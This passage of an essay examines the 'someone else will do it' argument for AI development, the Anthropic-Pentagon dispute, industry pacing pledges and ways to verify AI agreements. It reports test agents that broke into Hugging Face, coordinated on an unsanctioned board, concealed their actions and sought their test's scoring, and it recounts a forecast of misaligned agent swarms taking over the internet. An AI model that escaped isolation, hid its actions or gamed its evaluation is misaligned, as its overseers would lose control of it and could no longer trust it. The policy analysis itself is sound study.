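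The later AI companies may still have done some good, since one of them could reach dangerous AI first and handle it better. But the argument for founding them has to be about who gets there first, and any benefit has to be weighed against how much the extra company speeds up development. A newcomer can bring forward the date dangerous AI arrives by hiring more people, raising more money and finding methods that others copy. It can also draw in new competitors and make existing ones hurry.

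George also differs from an AI company in that he helps by being less zealous than the man he keeps out. He can work slowly and still hold the post for years. An AI company has to be about as fast as a reckless rival to finish ahead of it, and that speed also accelerates the field.

An example with invented numbers shows how speeding up development can cancel the benefit of a more careful developer. Suppose an existing company will build a dangerous AI system in ten years, with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer's system would have only a 10 percent chance of causing one. If the newcomer joins and each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall chance falls to 15 percent, a benefit of 5 percentage points. Now suppose that each year of safety research before the system arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 points. If the newcomer's entry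 brings the system forward by one year, the benefit shrinks to 3 points, and if it brings the system forward by two and a half years, there is no benefit.

The table varies two of the assumptions. The last column gives the largest speed-up at which joining still does no net harm.

| Newcomer's chance of finishing first | Existing company's risk once it has a rival | Overall risk before counting speed | Break-even speed-up |
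|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 15% | 2 years 6 months |
| 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 1 year 3 months |
| 50% | 24% | 17% | 1 year 6 months |
| 25% | 24% | 20.5% | None |

In the bottom row, the newcomer does harm even if it doesn't bring the date forward at all. It makes the existing company slightly less careful, and its chance of winning is too small to make up for that. A founder can therefore be wrong to start a company even if it would be twice as safe as its rival.

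These sums include only catastrophes. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would see earlier arrival as partly a gain and could accept a bigger speed-up. On the other hand, founders probably overrate how careful they are, since all of them can believe their company is the safest but at most one can be right.

The premise that someone else will build it is more often true for individuals. If an ordinary engineer turns down a job at a frontier developer, the company will probably hire someone nearly as good. So although founders use the excuse more, it works better for junior employees.

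### A refusal and its replacements

The argument had an unusually clear test in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) use its model Claude for certain purposes, and the department looked for another supplier. A government contract resembles George's post because the customer has a fixed need that several companies can fill.

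The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or use the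 Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits.

Hegseth was using the replaceability argument as a threat. Two days later Anthropic refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that frontier AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei also promised to help the department move smoothly to another provider, so he wasn't claiming that his refusal would stop it from doing anything.

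On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, according to Kahn (2026), OpenAI had a deal to supply models for classified systems in Anthropic's place. On May 1, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Next Web concluded that any company that sets limits on military use will lose its place to one that doesn't.

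That is mostly right, but replacing Claude was less simple than the argument predicts, partly because it took time. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported in mid-February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and the department allowed up to 180 days to remove it.

The terms changed as well. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" but lists limits. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has its own engineers involved. On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Amodei had described this practice four days earlier. Nobody can prove that his refusal produced the clause, but the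 department had just spent months rejecting such limits, and it agreed to this one during a public row over them.

It's unclear how much the surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract restricts, because it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the US government has for decades stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programs. The contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI responds that the contract locks in today's versions of those laws and policies, and that a cloud service couldn't run such weapons anyway.

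OpenAI also wrote that several frontier developers shared its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the department could have replaced any one company that refused, but if all of them had refused, it would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to force a company to comply. "Someone else will do it" was true for each company because it wasn't sure the others would refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities.

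The government also helped make the prediction true by punishing the company that refused. In August the California court found the punishment to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being branded a threat to national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If a supplier gives in under that threat, its agreement doesn't show that suppliers would have been willing anyway. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals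 court to rehear the case.

### Can a company refuse one thing and build the other?

Anthropic told the California court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This is close to George's reason for refusing. The company knew that its rivals would take the contract and still thought it should refuse.

Yet Anthropic defends its main business with the opposite reasoning. It describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less about safety. The older chemist could have given Amodei the same advice about surveillance. A scrupulous supplier might have monitored how the department used its models, which it could not do after leaving.

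The two positions can be made consistent. Anthropic believed Claude was unfit for the uses in question and said it couldn't see how the department used the model, so it had little prospect of making those uses safer by taking part. When it trains frontier models, it controls the work and can choose how carefully to do it. It might also say that refusing the department lost it one customer, while leaving the frontier would lose it nearly all its influence. These distinctions are reasonable, but by drawing them Anthropic would accept that "someone else will do it" never settles the question alone, and that it has to show why building superintelligence is acceptable when those uses were not.

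On November 18, 2026, as Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first with recursive self-improvement, although the company warns that this could concentrate too much power and leave people unable to control AI. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

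Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Several moral philosophers signed, including Kutz. So did the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In February he had called Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms "a beautiful act of integrity and principle" (Fortune, 2026), a view consistent with condemning the race. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories all saw a danger in any company that comes to think its own dominance serves "the greater good".

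The replaceability argument lets a company warn about a technology while building it without contradicting itself, and the statement doesn't address what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Its criticism about safety pledges is stronger. A careful builder helps only by staying more careful than the company it displaces. In the first row of the table, if competition raises the newcomer's risk from 10 percent to 15, half of the benefit disappears, and a speed-up of 15 months cancels the rest. Anthropic cited its rivals' behavior as the reason for dropping its commitment to pause. But if rivals can push a careful company to relax its standards, there is less reason to have a careful company in the race.

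Anthropic's defenders can point to evidence that it will sometimes sacrifice revenue for a principle. Amodei says that it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and the clash with the Pentagon put more at risk. The Chinese customers are the weaker example, because cutting them off also fits Anthropic's aim of staying ahead of China. Defenders can also point to the "race to the top", the company's hope that good practices will spread to competitors.

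Whether Anthropic should have been founded is a different question from whether it should close now. Closing wouldn't reverse any speed-up it caused in its first five years. Most of its researchers would move to other frontier developers, some of them less careful, and other companies would use its chips. Someone who thinks the founders made the race worse in 2021 could still want the company to continue in 2026. The same reasoning would justify keeping almost any large developer open indefinitely, however it began, so it's a stronger argument for regulating all of them than for defending Anthropic.

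### How the belief makes itself true

Suppose ten teams could each build a dangerous machine, and each would gladly hold back if it were sure the other nine would too. If every team is convinced that another will build it anyway, all ten start work. Their belief turns out to be correct, but only because they all held it.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of an AI race from the danger of talking about one. They warned that such talk can do harm even when nobody is racing, by making governments feel too insecure to cooperate or take their time, and that it can cause the race it describes. They wanted researchers to present AI as something countries could develop together for shared benefits. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the same warning to the claim that China is racing to superintelligence.

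Some of the people who tell that story gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Eisikovits noted that AI companies also profit when people think AI is inevitable. People who believe this stop asking whether they want the product and start asking how to adapt to it.

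Changing how people talk would help in some situations but hardly at all in others. In the worked assurance game, alarming speeches could lower a developer's confidence in its rival from 85 percent to 70, below the 78 percent it needs to hold back. It would then race, and its rival would have good reason to race too. Calmer speeches could keep both from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, calmer speeches would change nothing, because even a developer that trusts its rival completely gains by racing alone.

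Real incentives to compete would also remain if people stopped talking about a race. The Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman had publicly mentioned an American one. AI companies compete for customers who will pay more for a better model, and Anthropic's new shareholders want its next model to outsell OpenAI's. Armed forces also want what these models can do.

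## Can competitors slow down together?

P4, the premise that no agreement to hold back could be checked and enforced in time, became a practical question in 2026. In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement on competitive pressure that 1,386 people have now signed. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked for tools that would give the world "the option to buy time", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

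The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where companies that would all prefer a slowdown may still race because they don't know what the others want. Signing required little commitment, however, since an employee could sign and continue training the next model. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing has to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

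### A break-in and a plan

The concern grew that summer when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test. Martin writes that the agents also concealed what they were doing.

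The attack did little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one man's forecast, but he also pointed out that similar, milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it. If they all did, they would all raise their estimates of the danger, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

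Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent "employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

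The first step bears most directly on P4. A company that says it has slowed down can't easily prove it, because outsiders see only the models it releases. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the claim, and a rival that believed them would have less reason to hurry.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now favors slowing down and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right that weak models limited alignment research, but that argument doesn't apply to methods for counting chips or inspecting data centers. Engineers could have worked on those in 2023 whatever the models could do, and three years later the employees complained that the world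 still lacked them.

### What the rivals promised

Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Musk also supported the call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Neither agreeing that the industry should slow down nor promising to admit evaluators commits a company to a particular speed.

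Investors took the idea more seriously, and AI shares fell that week. Martin notes that spending on AI infrastructure may reach 2.5 percent of US economic output next year. A slowdown that hurt the developers would therefore hurt the whole economy, which gives the government a reason to hesitate to enforce one.

On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

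- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the accord's layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while according to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

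The four layers work only if managers act on bad news. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor or a board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously. But the accord does not penalize a company that ignores its auditor, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign it.

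The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. These meetings could lead to a limit on the pace of AI development, but they could also give the companies a reason to tell Congress that it need not act.

### Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, at the end of a state visit by Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also planned a memorandum on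 crisis communications between their armed forces.

Reporters compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which let leaders talk in a crisis but did not remove any missiles. The AI channel likewise sets no limits, but it could reduce disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which is partly why developers and governments race. A rival's report that its own system had escaped would be hard to dismiss as propaganda.

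Governments dislike making such reports. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. An AI system that escapes inside a company's network may leave nothing for other countries to detect. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

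*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If they had done so, each would have learned something about how careful the other was. The report also says that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

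Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The rule is sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

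The United States had also tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could strain relations. The curbs also reinforce the Chinese complaint that pacing is a Cold War script. To Beijing, safety talks combined with export controls look like an invitation to slow down while the United States keeps China short of chips, which would turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one.

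The complaint serves China's interests, but it points to a real difficulty. Export controls give American companies the lead that would let them slow down, but they also give China less reason to join an agreement. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. That would trade part of its lead for information, and many people who favor pacing, including Amodei, want both.

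### A speed limit in law

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, host embedded evaluators, obey a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. At the same time, he announced a six-week training delay at Anthropic.

The speed limit would require every frontier developer to wait before using a new model to improve the next one, as Anthropic now does for 14 days. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Amodei proposes that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company under competitive pressure, which accepts a short wait on its own and would accept a longer one if its rivals had to wait too.

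Somebody would have to define "new model" and "research". A company could release thirty small updates a year and argue that none was a new model. It could also say that a model was fixing bugs in a product when the same code was speeding up its training runs. Evaluators with access to the company's records could catch some of this, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from the essay. A federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. He agrees with both, but thinks liability alone doesn't give companies enough incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed the value of everything they own.

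### Competition law

American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and competitors who jointly delay their products look like a cartel. There are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled the case. Good intentions are also a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to restrain price competition to protect public safety.

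Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Constantin points out that companies in Europe can't ask for one, because since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. The US has a precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government used a 1950 law to let medical suppliers coordinate under official oversight, with protection from antitrust suits.

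Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few companies that may legally discuss how fast to train models could easily move on to prices, or to safety standards that only large companies can afford. A narrow waiver could forbid those subjects and require an official to attend, but officials often know less than the people they supervise.

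Companies can also slow down in two ways that need no waiver. First, a company may slow down on its own and hope that others follow, as long as they make no agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and neither needed permission. Such pauses are legal but fragile, because each company can resume without warning. Second, a law can set the pace for everybody, and companies that obey it aren't conspiring. Competition law is therefore much more of an obstacle to self-regulation than to slowing down, and it can't explain why the government has not acted.

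### Finding the chips and checking the training

A limit on training does little unless inspectors know where the chips are. If a country has a million advanced AI chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them, the missing 20,000 may still be enough to train a frontier model. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A large plant may separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1 percent error in measuring it leaves 80 kilograms in doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

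Chips are easier to track than plutonium in one respect, because each could carry an identity that is hard to forge. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Mowshowitz says it is one of three bills that Amodei supports. The same technology could help track chips under an agreement to slow down, but it would not help with chips already sold or those China makes for itself.

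Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, the chips regularly record a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer keeps a full record of the training. An inspector later uses that record to rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted chips and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

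Random checks usually catch large frauds but often miss small ones. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the training record and an inspector reruns 30 random stretches of it, the chance of missing the fraud is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the developer has falsified only a hundredth, the chance is about 74 percent. These checks can't detect forbidden training on chips that the inspector never found.

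In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest combining six verification methods because any one can fail. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three on people, through channels such as whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat all six to avoid detection. If each method caught a violation half the time and they failed independently, the chance of escaping all six would be 1 in 64. Real failures are less independent, since a government able to corrupt a chip's security might also intimidate its engineers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attack.

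People may be the cheapest way to check compliance, but they can be slow. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program some fifteen years after it expanded, and a few months may decide an AI race. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would be quicker, at least inside the United States. It is much harder to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese evaluators employee-level access, or DeepSeek giving it to Americans, because an inspector who can see a model may be able to steal it. Amodei delayed Anthropic's training partly to protect its models from theft, and letting foreign inspectors in would increase that risk.

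This conflict between openness and security is why verification researchers put so much effort into methods that confirm one fact about a training run, such as its size, and reveal nothing else. If engineers can make such methods work, P4 will be much weaker. For now, governments could probably count most large data centers but would have to guess about much of what happens inside them.

### Those who stay outside

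An agreement among American companies leaves out China, and one between the United States and China leaves out everybody else. An outsider that is three months behind and continues at full speed catches up in six months if the members develop at half speed.

Amodei would rely on export controls to hold other countries back, so that democracies can slow down together without losing their lead. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organization, replies that if the risks are as great as he says, governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. It proposes that the UN General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting standards, and a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them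 where necessary.

A UN process would partly address the Chinese complaint, since the United States would not be writing the rules alone. But it would probably be slow, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can each veto action by the Security Council. The institute wants to draw on decades of arms control, in which the main limits on the largest arsenals came from direct talks between the two countries that owned them. A wider treaty could follow an agreement between the United States and China.

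The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could be a model for bringing other countries into an agreement to slow AI development. States that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Since a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, governments could allow sales only to countries that accept inspections. Most countries would have little choice at first, but over time the policy would reward anyone who learned to make chips without those suppliers, as China is already trying to do.

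### Better methods

Even perfect control over chips would not hold capabilities still, because better methods cut the computing power that a given capability needs by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, on the estimates Barnett cites. Suppose that an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, it would have to lower the cap every year:

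| Years after the agreement | Cap if methods improve 3 times a year | Cap if methods improve 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the low rate, the cap stays above the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 (about 3 × 10^23 operations) for at least three years, so regulators would still deal mostly with large companies. At the high rate, the cap falls below a tenth of that amount by the second year, and regulators would have to watch universities and small businesses.

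Governments could restrict the research as well as the chips. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence. This addresses the problem directly, but governments would have to police ideas. A better training method may fit on a page, and a researcher can test it on a small computer before anyone notices. The ban would also cover work that makes ordinary AI cheaper, since the two kinds of research overlap.

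Amodei's speed limit is more modest and would restrict how soon companies may use new models for AI research. If AI does a growing share of that research, the limit would slow the discovery of better methods without forbidding any of them. It would have less effect in a country where people still did most of the work, and no effect on a company that secretly ignored it.

### Should they slow down at all?

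Some people oppose slowing down even if everyone could do it together, because the delay would harm people. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who believes this has to consider the deaths during a slowdown that faster development could have prevented.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. These assumptions are invented, and both sides can dispute them. Researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so the delay would probably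 lead to fewer deaths than this. But someone who thinks that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that a year of extra safety work would achieve little, can reasonably reject a slowdown.

Other critics want limits but don't trust the companies to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that those concerns didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who change what banks do because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

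He is right about the supervisors. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it, but under a voluntary scheme the company decides what happens next and whether the evaluator may stay. Amodei's November principles partly answer this objection, since they would write evaluators into law. Whether they answer it fully depends on the penalties and on whether legislators or companies choose them. The leader's interest in a slowdown is more a reason to examine its details, such as which companies a rule covers, than to reject every slowdown a leader proposes.

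People who want a halt think pacing is too weak because it would only delay a disaster. In October 2025, a public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

A halt might be easier to check than a slowdown. If an agreement bans large training runs, inspectors who find one know that somebody has broken it. If it allows development at half speed, they have to judge how fast a developer is improving its models, which even the developer's own staff may not know. However, a cheater gains more under a halt because everyone else has stopped, and fewer governments would sign one. An agreement could combine the two by banning training above a set size and letting the parties raise the limit together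 as safety research advances.

### How strong is P4 now?

For American companies, P4 is weak, because one government can bind them all and the leaders of four competing developers have publicly favored slowing down. By December they still lacked a law requiring it, and the president's opposition to new rules explains this better than any technical difficulty does. A company that says coordination is impossible should be able to show that it has asked the government for a binding rule.

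Between the United States and China, P4 is much harder to dismiss. The two governments have announced a dialogue, an incident channel and some shared principles, but no limit on the speed of development and no inspections, so neither has had a chance to cheat or to catch the other cheating. The lack of such an agreement doesn't prove that one can't work. Truman's government didn't seriously try for a hydrogen bomb pledge in 1949 either, so we can't tell from that case whether the Soviet Union would have kept one.

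The usual penalty for breaking an arms control agreement is that the other side stops obeying it too. This is enough only if the honest side can still catch up. A large lead in chips would give the United States more time to respond to a violation, but China would have much less, so it might demand stricter inspections than the United States would.

The words "in time" are the most worrying part of P4. Chips with reliable security features would take years to design, make and install, and AI companies expect to automate much of their research before then. If governments wait until they trust each other before funding verification, it may not be ready when they need it, and P4 would then be true because they had assumed it was. The research can start before any agreement, and either country could fund it alone. Trump and Xi have agreed to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could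 at least settle who answers the incident channel and what counts as an incident.
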